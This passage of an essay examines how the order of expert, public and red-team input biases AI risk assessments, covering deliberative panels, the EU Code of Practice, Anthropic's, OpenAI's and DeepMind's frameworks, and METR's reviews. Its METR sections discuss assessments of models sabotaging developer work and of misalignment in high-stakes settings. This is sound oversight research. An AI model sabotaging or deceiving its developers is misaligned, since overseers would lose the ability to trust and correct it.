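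The experiment changed the order of two topics, and both groups heard from experts throughout, so it can't show what would have happened if the public had deliberated before any expert spoke. The joint session on Sunday may also have removed an order effect that existed on Saturday night. Still, the middle survey shows the danger of running out of time. If the weekend had ended at Saturday lunchtime, one group would have leaned towards local control and the other against it.

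Discussion may also protect a group from another kind of order effect. Suppose a public panel has three equal camps, which rank the options for the hospital model as follows:

- release it, restrict it, withhold it
- restrict it, withhold it, release it
- withhold it, release it, restrict it

Any of the three options can win, depending on the order of the votes. If the panel first votes between release and restriction, release wins but then loses to withholding. If it first votes between restriction and withholding, release wins in the end. If it first votes between release and withholding, restriction wins in the end.

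This can't happen if everyone agrees that restriction is the middle option and nobody ranks it last. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a shared ordering of this kind. Over the weekend, that share rose from 52% to 80% for revenue sharing, but only from 77% to 81% for the airport.

### Experts first, or the public first

When experts go first, they draw up the options and estimate the consequences, and the public then reacts to them. This gives the public something definite to discuss and avoids spending days on a plan that can't work. But the experts may leave out what the public cares about most.

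*Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1989 plan to spread sewage sludge on a university's research farm in New Jersey. Nine experts met to rate the risks and possible rules before residents were consulted. The experts were convinced that residents would worry about smell, traffic and polluted groundwater, but residents were mainly worried that their farming community would come to be seen as a waste dump and that pollutants would damage the farmland over the long term. They also wanted to know whether the plan was fair.

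The organisers had asked residents to help write the conditions for the permit. The residents rejected the project itself, took over the process and met without the organisers' facilitators. The university then withdrew its proposal. A panel convened by an AI developer may likewise refuse to discuss safeguards if nobody has asked it whether the model should be released. But a different order might not have saved the project, because the neighbours would still have had the sludge next to their land.

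If the public goes first, it can say which harms matter before experts decide what to measure. In *Citizen Panels for Hazard Management*, Renn et al. argue that involving people from the start makes them more likely to accept the final decision. They add that officials might resist this because people worried about their health may recommend expensive measures that reduce the risk only slightly, and because different groups within the public want different things.

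California has tried this approach with AI. In May 2026 the state opened an online consultation to every resident, and in October it published the participants' priorities. According to the governor's announcement, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the most popular themes were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Some participants were more specific, including one who suggested testing models for bias before release. But the main themes are too broad to determine what a red team should test or when a developer should delay a model. The participants also chose to take part, so their priorities may not match those of other Californians.

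Broad statements can also hide disagreement. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated members of the public and write rules for governing groups of AI agents. The agents agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 trials. Agents disagreed more when asked to divide a fixed budget between four safety priorities. A developer that consults the public first might therefore learn more by asking people to choose between harms than by asking which harms concern them.

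### Renn's three-step procedure

Renn and colleagues describe a procedure that divides the work among three groups. Peter Dienel developed the original version in Germany in the early 1970s, and Ortwin Renn later modified it.

1. Organisations with a stake in the decision name the criteria for judging the options. Researchers interview each organisation, arrange its concerns into a "value tree" that runs from general values to specific measures, and combine the trees. An organisation can give no weight to a criterion it dislikes, but it can't remove it.
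2. Experts estimate how each option performs on each criterion. They work in groups of three or four, and the groups furthest from the median have to defend their estimates to everyone. The experts then form new groups and try again.
3. Panels of about 25 randomly chosen citizens spend several days learning about the options, questioning witnesses and deciding how much each criterion matters. They can add criteria before making their recommendations.

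Here is how it might work for the hospital model. Suppose the experts score two options from 0 to 100 on two criteria:

| | Preventing attacks | Usefulness to programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 40 | 90 |
| Delay and improve the filter | 80 | 50 |

A panel that gives preventing attacks 60% of the weight would score release at 60 and delay at 68. A panel that gives it 40% would score them at 70 and 62, and so would prefer release. The two panels accept the same facts but want different things. (In Renn's procedure, the scores are only an aid. If they conflict with someone's overall judgement, the organisers encourage that person to look for the reason, and the recommendation follows the overall judgement.)

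The procedure doesn't let interest groups choose the weights, because they would be tempted to pick weights that favoured their preferred option. It also keeps experts from deciding what matters. But the citizens see the experts' estimates before choosing weights, so the order doesn't fully protect them from the experts' influence.

The largest trial was a study of West German energy policy begun in 1982. Thirteen organisations produced 141 criteria, about 30 experts assessed four energy scenarios, and 24 citizen panels met for four days each. The panels unanimously rejected the high-supply scenario and favoured conservation and efficiency. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for the time being. Only 20% of the people invited took part, although participants resembled the population in age, sex and education.

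The scientists, officials and interest groups who reviewed the study valued the first two steps but disagreed about the third. Some doubted that untrained citizens could handle complex data, and pointed out that panel members don't have to answer for the results. Others compared the panels to consultants who inform elected officials without replacing them.

In New Jersey, few local groups were interested in taking part, so the organisers shortened the first step to a literature review and interviews with local groups. This may be why the residents' main concerns came as a surprise. But the two projects also differed in country, subject and scale, so comparing them can't show how much the first step contributed. No experiment seems to have tested the three-step procedure against the simpler orders.

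Renn and colleagues consider the procedure unsuitable for yes-or-no decisions because panels tend to reject any new development, especially if the benefits go elsewhere. An AI developer that asked a panel only "should we release this model?" could have the same problem. It would probably learn more by offering several real options, such as a restricted release or a delay.

### Public deliberation on AI

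Since 2023, AI companies have sponsored several exercises of this kind. The earliest example in *Let the Public Govern AI*, Tech Policy Press' overview of the field, is a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 people helped draft a "constitution" of principles for AI. The public took part early in the process, but they considered how a model should behave, not how much risk its release may create.

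Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab then ran a forum on AI chatbots in several countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants generally viewed AI more positively afterwards, and that the views of people who had used chatbots and those who had not became more similar. The organisers surveyed a control group in each country, which makes it less likely that news coverage caused the changes.

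In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked Americans about rules for AI systems that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants nationally and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The proposals came from an existing Colorado law, so legislators had chosen the options before the public deliberated.

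At a larger forum the following month, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. The topics were chosen less independently, because the forum was to cover questions the industry was already considering. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped check the briefing, also advised the forum.

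Participants were happy to use agents for low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these when the agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. These findings are useful to a company designing a product, but they don't show what chance of a serious failure participants would accept, or whether they would want a model withheld.

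Neither the lab nor the companies have reported that the forum changed a decision about risk. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings and calls consultation an important step, but doesn't identify anything Meta did differently.

The strongest claim of influence comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, which also runs international surveys and discussions called Global Dialogues. Its post *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and shape their evaluation plans. If so, the public affected what the experts looked for, which is an example of path dependence. The post's summary doesn't name any test added or release changed as a result.

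Many companies also lack a clear limit on acceptable risk for the public to influence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from other dangerous industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the public more power through a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would let the public help set the limit.

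AI could make such consultations cheaper, but may introduce order effects of its own. Anthis and colleagues randomised the speaking order in nearly 6,000 budget discussions between AI agents that represented simulated people. The later an agent spoke, the closer the final budget was to what its person wanted. Agents also had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The experiment didn't test discussions between real people, but anyone who uses agents to represent the public should at least vary which one speaks last.

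Anthis and colleagues also tested the method with 746 real people. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, but they liked being represented by an agent better than giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Before the group discussion, agents interviewed the people they represented, partly to keep the first opinions expressed from anchoring everyone else.

### Facts and acceptable risk

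Whether experts should speak first depends on what the public has to decide. Suppose a nurse on the hospital panel thinks there is a 40% chance of an attack, then lowers her estimate to 5% after hearing that the experts estimate 3%. The experts' number has anchored her, but it has probably also made her more accurate. The experts could be wrong, as they were about the novices in the wet-lab trial, so she should hear how they reached their figure and who disagrees. But she has little reason to guess the probability before hearing any evidence.

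The experts may know how often a filter fails, but they have no special knowledge of how many cancelled operations are acceptable in exchange for a better coding tool. If the nurse accepts a 3% risk only because the experts seemed comfortable with it, the developer has measured the experts' tolerance again instead of hers.

One precaution is to ask the panel how much risk it would accept before it sees the experts' estimate. Suppose the panel sets a limit of 1%, then learns that the estimate is 3% and raises its limit to 4%. As with experts who depart from their advance estimates, the panel should give a reason for the change, such as learning that the model would also help hospitals to repair their software. Otherwise, it may have adjusted its limit only to fit the estimate.

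However, people can't set a sensible limit without knowing what the model is for, what an attack could do to patients, and what would happen if the developer waited. Experts have to provide that information, and Renn and colleagues admit that no briefing is completely unbiased. They divide their own material into facts that all the experts accept, competing interpretations of those facts, and expert opinions. An AI developer could give the panel the accepted facts first and hold back any expert's opinion about acceptable risk until the panel has recorded its own.

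Even a survey question can convey the experts' opinion to the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The wording came from a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed. The poll shows that many voters agreed with that statement, but it doesn't show which AI risk they would have put first unprompted.

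Some questions mix facts and values so closely that the developer has to split them before asking anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define their limits with words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. An expert who calls a hospital attack severe is both predicting its effects and judging how bad they are. The developer could ask experts how many hospitals would lose their computers and for how long, then ask the public at what point the harm becomes severe.

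## What order do today's safety frameworks and the EU code prescribe?

A developer that wanted to separate facts from values in this way, or to collect private estimates before a test, would have to fit the extra steps into rules that already set much of the order. These rules determine who lists the risks, who tests the model, who reads the report and who decides. They were written mostly to prevent careless releases, apparently with little thought for order effects. None of the texts described below requires anyone to record a risk estimate before reading the developer's.

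### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a provider to complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the risks that the model could create, and write scenarios for each one.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, modelling how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity.
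3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add protections and start again from step 1.

Companies that sign the voluntary Code commit to these steps. The order within step 2 is much looser, because its parts "may overlap" and a provider may need to repeat them. But the background information has to inform the design of the tests, so a provider must gather at least some of it first. This background work can include expert panels, public surveys and community consultations, but a provider can skip them because they are only examples in a list of eight methods that also includes web searches and market analyses.

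If the hospital developer followed the Code and chose to hold a panel and a consultation, it would use what it learned from them to brief the red team. The Code wouldn't require it to go back to either group with the test results.

Two of the Code's provisions reduce the harm an incomplete first list can do. First, four dangers are always on the list, whatever a panel thinks of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Second, the tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The hospital developer would have to assess cyberattacks, but the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios, and these might leave out infusion pumps.

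Some testing happens before the four steps begin. Providers run lighter tests throughout development, at points they define in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute, and the results can trigger a full assessment. When listing risks, providers must also consider what they already know about the model. So in practice the Code's order is similar to OpenAI's for red-teaming, which also starts with a quick look at the model.

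The Code's closest equivalent to a forecast made before a test is its requirement that a provider estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached. The provider may use surveys and other forecasts to make the estimate, and anyone who sees it can later compare it with what happened. But the provider makes the forecast itself, and the tiers mainly describe what models can do rather than how likely they are to cause harm.

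The provider also has to set its limits on acceptable risk in advance, in its safety framework. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Neither deadline depends on when the tests take place, so the provider could still be deciding its limits as the first results arrive. It can also change them later, as long as it records how, why and when. The record at least lets the regulator check whether the provider changed a limit just after a bad result.

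Outside evaluators have a stronger role in the Code than panels or the public. Independent evaluators must also test a model unless it is similar to one already judged safe, or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. They produce new evidence instead of just commenting on the provider's. They are entitled to past test results where appropriate, but the European Commission sets no rule about when they should see these or the provider's own risk estimate. An evaluator who has heard that the company's red team succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts may stop looking once she gets a similar result. The Code mentions blinding only in its glossary, as a way to reduce bias among people who label test outputs.

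The EU's AI Office, which supervises these providers, may even receive a provider's conclusion before the full evidence. Providers normally send the office a full report by the release date. A provider that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the full test results. Officials could then have the company's argument for three weeks before they can check it against those results.

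The full report does help them somewhat to form their own view. It must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The provider must also explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. It centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months:

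1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the comments and make the decision.
4. They share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors.
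5. If the policy calls for a formal external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

Formal reviewers therefore usually start after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board and trust read the report, and may later require this. Even then, the review would not necessarily come before the chief executive's approval.

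The timing matters most when Anthropic argues that a risk is acceptable partly because other companies' models already create it. If a report relies heavily on that argument, the board and trust must approve the report themselves. The current timetable allows them to do so before the outside comments arrive.

The policy requires a formal review only if a report covers models that have passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the power to request a review.

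Nobody in this sequence has to estimate the risk before reading Anthropic's estimate. Colleagues receive a draft that already contains a conclusion. External reviewers comment on the quality of the reasoning, the overall level of risk and any key claims they disagree with. This process should be good at catching errors, but reading that a risk is low and then looking for mistakes is a different task from working out the risk from the test results.

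An AI reviewer may have the same limitation. The August 2026 Risk Report includes a review of its misalignment section by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review comes immediately after the overall assessment of the risk and evaluates that assessment rather than making a separate one.

Anthropic makes some decisions to use a model before publishing the Risk Report that covers them. It doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It has 30 days to publish its analysis after judging that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic considers whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Hindsight bias could affect that judgement, because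 a risky decision may look sound if nothing has gone wrong.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied more on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic now makes a broader argument about each model's risks. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons, but the change also makes it easier to explain away a worrying score.

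Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and introduced the Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was partly meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but points out that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the state laws

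OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, sets out a similar sequence:

1. Staff run automated tests, followed by closer investigation where it is needed.
2. They write a report on the model's capabilities and, if these are high enough, another on its safeguards.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation.
4. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

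OpenAI's advisory group can consult outside experts before it makes a recommendation. These experts would give their views earlier than Anthropic's formal reviewers do, but consulting them is optional, and they comment on evidence OpenAI has compiled.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, starts with the threats:

1. The company works out which capabilities could lead to severe harm, and at what level.
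2. It tests models for early signs that they are approaching those levels.
3. If a model reaches one, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. A governance body within the company has to find the safety case adequate before general release.

At both companies, the people who decide start from a case their colleagues wrote. Both companies revise these documents regularly, so some details may have changed.

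State laws in California and New York leave the order largely to developers. A developer could survey experts before its tests, after them or not at all and still comply with either law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

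### What METR saw, and when

Outside evaluators can make independent estimates even if no rule requires them to. METR's work with Anthropic shows how hard this is in practice.

In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR drafts of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how both the report and the review changed during the process. This process is a good way to remove mistakes, but someone who sees only the final versions can't easily tell whether Anthropic or METR moved closer to the other's view.

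METR's later reviews make changes in its assessments easier to trace. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two successive versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between its reviews. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section on automated research. These reviews resemble a forensic examiner's record of each change of mind, but METR's first review was already a response to Anthropic's argument.

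For the May review, METR also received Anthropic's internal review of the report. The forensic worksheet classes a colleague's conclusion as irrelevant to an examiner, but METR had more reason to see the internal review because it was partly judging how well Anthropic checks its own work. METR didn't simply defer to Anthropic, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

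Two documents from this autumn show the difference between reviewing a developer's report and investigating the developer. They are Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November.

| | October review | November assessment |
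|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Material | Anthropic's internal August report | Internal data, staff surveys and interviews, plus the private August report |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's conclusion | The risk was probably low, but the report's case for this was weak | Models were improving about twice as fast as before |

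In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's account to work from. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

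A review like this can find gaps in an argument, but it can't show whether the developer's conclusion influenced the reviewers. They may have agreed that the risk was low because it was low, because Anthropic had chosen reassuring evidence, or because they had read "low" before forming a view. Their criticism of the report doesn't rule out the last explanation, because an anchor can influence people even when they have no reason to trust it, as in the rigged wheel of fortune experiment. To separate these explanations, METR would have needed other reviewers to judge the same evidence with Anthropic's conclusions removed.

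The November assessment drew on much more evidence. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on data about released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's estimate of the speed-up in progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

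The exact figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, which applies if AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause of the increase. Brinsa (2026) reports these figures in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

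The policy's own example shows how small the difference is between 1.97 and 2. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, their combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain, while 1.97 times the normal rate gives a gain of about 76-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

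METR had its own access to the data, so it could show that Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private figures. It still couldn't rule out anchoring, because Anthropic had shared the private report as part of the same project. METR's estimate of about two is close to Anthropic's, as we would expect if both had read the data correctly. But reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and people who know that the company's figure is just below two may find the methods that agree with it more convincing. Nothing suggests that this happened, but only estimates written down before anyone opened the report could rule it out.

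Outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating the analysis, because so much of the evidence is secret. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Knowing the answer beforehand probably has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous in this way.

METR came closer to an independent estimate in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR then made its own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside these companies, instead of reviewing a report the companies had written. But it did this work from February 16 to March 16, while it was also reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Unless different people did the two jobs, the assessors already knew what Anthropic thought about a closely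 related risk.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for more investigations of this kind because companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra says outsiders should form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This argument is about evidence, but it also bears on order. An investigator who starts with her own hypothesis has less need to start with the company's answer, and readers who can see the evidence can check whether that answer swayed her.

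Closer access may make it harder for evaluators to judge risks independently of a company's staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. These evaluators should see far more than the October reviewers did, but they will also hear every day what Anthropic's staff think about the risks. The added evidence probably justifies that exposure, because a blind estimate isn't very useful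 when it rests on little evidence.

### Why developers keep this order

Companies don't usually defend the order of their steps, but the reasons they give for their rules explain much of it. One reason is that the developer is responsible for the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on both the assessment and the release. The EU Code likewise requires the provider to justify going ahead. The developer also knows its model best, and reviewers find it easier to criticise a definite claim than a folder of test results. Responsibility for the decision is a reason for the developer to decide last, but it doesn't require everyone else to start by reading the developer's conclusion.

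Time is a more practical obstacle. Anthropic used to test its models at least every three months, but changed this to six in 2024 because teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late to get better results. Companies release their models soon after finishing them, so a 30-day external review before every release would be a serious delay. It takes much less time to write down an estimate before reading a report's conclusion, since one has to read the report anyway.

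Anthropic also had few examples to follow. Its policy describes external review as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

Secrecy limits who can take part. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious people and that some is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions to the November assessment were meant to remove information that could speed up its competitors. Access has also narrowed inside the company. Since July, Anthropic has had to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it. Secrecy is a reason to keep the group of readers small, but it has no bearing on whether they see the test results before the conclusion, since they are allowed to read both.

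## Which order would the evidence support for a frontier developer, and how could it be tested?

A developer could therefore show its reviewers the same documents in a better order without disclosing anything more. To compare the options, suppose a company has finished a model with strong biology skills and hopes to release it in six weeks. The company wants to know how likely the model is to help an amateur cause a serious disease outbreak within two years. It has a red team, enough volunteers for a short uplift trial using harmless laboratory tasks, and ten biosecurity experts who have agreed to keep the results secret.

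### Three sequences for one assessment

If the tests come first, the testers work for four weeks and the experts read their report in the fifth. In the trial, 30% of the volunteers with the model finish the tasks, compared with 10% of those without it. After a day's work each, the experts settle on a risk of 2%. They have used up-to-date facts, but they made no forecasts beforehand against which to check their reaction to the results. They also joined too late to direct the testers to anything the tests missed.

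If the experts come first, they each spend a day in the first week listing threats, and they estimate the risk at 0.5%. The testers then take four weeks to work through the list. This order saves the testers from chasing implausible dangers, and the experts never need to see secret results. But because the experts can't respond to the results, the company's own staff have to decide how far the trial should raise the 0.5% estimate, when they are hoping to release the model.

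In a mixed sequence, the experts make private forecasts in the first week, while the testers are working, and return in the fifth week. This takes no longer than putting the tests first, but each expert works for about 16 hours instead of 8. The hours below are invented, and the ratings of the evidence are based mostly on the auditing, forensic and group-estimation experiments described earlier.

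| Step | Guards against | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A coordinator fixes the questions, the risk limit and the date for revealing results | Moving the limit to fit the result | Mostly common sense | A few days of staff time |
| 2. Experts privately estimate the risk, forecast the test results and make conditional forecasts | Copying one another, hindsight bias | Good for privacy, mixed for committing to a number | 8 hours per expert, no secrets |
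| 3. A separate team tests the model without seeing the estimates | Testers finding what the experts expect | Fairly good | No expert hours, but strict control of files |
| 4. Experts read the results, half of them in each order | Recency | Good evidence of the bias, little on the remedy | 2 hours per expert, access to secret results |
| 5. Experts estimate again in private, then compare this with their forecasts | Overreacting to a vivid result | Weak | 2 hours per expert |
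| 6. Experts discuss their differences | Blunders, knowledge that only one person has | Moderate | 3 hours per expert |
| 7. Experts give a last private estimate, and the coordinator takes the median | Pressure to agree | Moderate | 1 hour per expert |

Ten experts is at the top of the range Hanea and colleagues give as current advice. They also report a guideline of 20 questions a day, but know of no study that measured how performance changes as the number of questions increases.

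In the third step, the red team doesn't see the experts' probabilities, but it could still use their list of threats. The coordinator, who has the same job as the case manager in Linear Sequential Unmasking, could send the list to half of the red team and let the other half explore without it. The company would then benefit from the experts' guidance without depending on it completely.

### The dispute over early estimates

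The second step is the most contentious. *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) reports an experiment in which 54 people looked at a bowl of 3,000 peas. About half wrote down an estimate of the number, which the experimenter recorded, while the rest only looked. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615, and gave a final answer. That average was closer to the truth than most of the first estimates, but the people who had written one down made less use of it, and their final answers were on average 512 peas further from the truth than the others'.

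Hiding experts' names might not solve this. The published version of the research, Falk and Zimmermann's *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), attributes the effect to an internal desire for consistency, which people could feel even if nobody else saw their first answer.

An audience does seem to make the problem worse. In another of the 2011 experiments, people estimated twice how often a letter appeared in a text. Their two answers differed by 54 on average, but by only 17 when someone would use both answers to select people for another task. Without that selection, people whose answers changed less were also more accurate, but this link disappeared once consistency was rewarded. A developer that invites experts back because their estimates rarely change may therefore be selecting for consistency rather than accuracy.

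Other experiments favour committing in advance. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, had people predict their score on a hard anagram task either before or after doing it. Those who predicted beforehand changed their view of their verbal ability more. In a later study, when people committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before they knew the results, their initial beliefs no longer predicted how they evaluated the evidence, and they updated more.

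The two sets of results may differ because people committed to different things. The pea-counters wrote down the very number they would later have to change. Ebersole's participants predicted a result or decided how to judge it, and either could make a surprise harder to explain away. If that is the reason, the experts should forecast the test results and make conditional forecasts, and the coordinator should work out their overall estimates. Suppose an expert gives these figures:

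| Trial result | Chance of this result | Risk of an outbreak if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no help | 60% | 0.4% |
| Moderate help | 30% | 1% |
| Large help | 10% | 4% |

Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.94%. This gives the developer its baseline without her ever having had to commit to that figure. She might still cling to her conditional forecasts, though, and no experiment seems to have compared the two methods directly.

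It is also unclear whether to remind experts of their forecasts when they estimate again. Economists who run surveys usually avoid such reminders for fear of anchoring. Researchers in Germany registered a trial on the question, *Eliciting expectation posteriors*. Until there is better evidence, the coordinator could hand out a blank form for the fifth step and show experts their forecasts only after collecting it. An expert whose new estimate differs from her forecast would then have to explain why, but could keep either number.

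### Objections to the mixed sequence

Experts who can't see the tests may work from outdated facts, as those who made the virology forecasts did. The coordinator can reduce this risk by briefing them on everything public, including results for earlier models, and withholding only the new tests. Conditional forecasts also help, because they cover results that an expert thinks unlikely. But they can't cover a danger that nobody has imagined, and for such a danger the only estimates will be those made after the experts see the tests.

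Some findings are too urgent to wait for the fifth week. If a tester discovers that the model gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, the security staff need to know that day. The staff can act without telling the experts, who are estimating a risk and don't control the model. The company should decide in the first week which results testers must report immediately. The METR post on the lessons of the wet-lab trial makes the related argument that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them takes months.

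Following the order could also become routine. By the fourth release, the experts might be copying their old forecasts while the company cites its seven steps as proof that the model is safe. To guard against this, the company could publish the forecasts next to the results and check which steps are worth the time they take. If the final estimates are no more accurate than those made before the discussion, on questions with known answers, the company could drop the discussion and save 30 expert hours.

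### Parallel stages and repeated loops

There may be no single best order. In a parallel assessment, the experts, the red team and the trial would start at the same time and learn nothing about one another's work until the end. No stage could then bias another, and the assessment would take only as long as its slowest part. But if the red team found a new weakness in the second week, the trial would not test it.

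Repeated loops solve that problem, because a poor starting point matters less if people can go back. After the reveal, the company could run another week of tests on whatever surprised or divided the experts, then ask for new estimates. The hospital committee that spent its time on fraudulent emails could have looked at infusion pumps in a second round.

A company could abuse loops by stopping when it likes the answer. Suppose the evidence supports a risk above the company's limit, but each round independently has a 20% chance of producing an estimate below it. If the company can run up to four rounds and stop at the first reassuring one, it has a 59% chance of getting the answer it wants. It should fix the number of rounds beforehand, or at least base the decision on the evidence from all of them.

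Loops also suit trials that are too slow for a release schedule. According to METR's post, if evidence were needed constantly, researchers could keep one trial running and recruit new volunteers as models come out. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the volunteers are in place. Experts could revise their forecasts whenever results arrived.

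### The missing experiment

All of this rests on evidence from other fields, so a direct test would be valuable. In the simplest test, every participant would read the same two finished reports about an AI model, one from an expert panel and one from a red team, in a randomly assigned order. The reports should disagree, because order probably matters little when they point the same way. Participants would give their estimates only after reading both reports, and would not discuss them.

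Before anyone starts, the researchers would publish their questions and scoring rule. They would then compare the average estimates from the two orders to see whether there is an order effect, and the average errors to see which order gives more accurate estimates. To measure the errors, they would need questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the success rate in an uplift trial that has finished but isn't public. Parry and colleagues had 12 questions with known answers in their study of the wet-lab trial.

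The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real. If d is the difference between the orders in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each order is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

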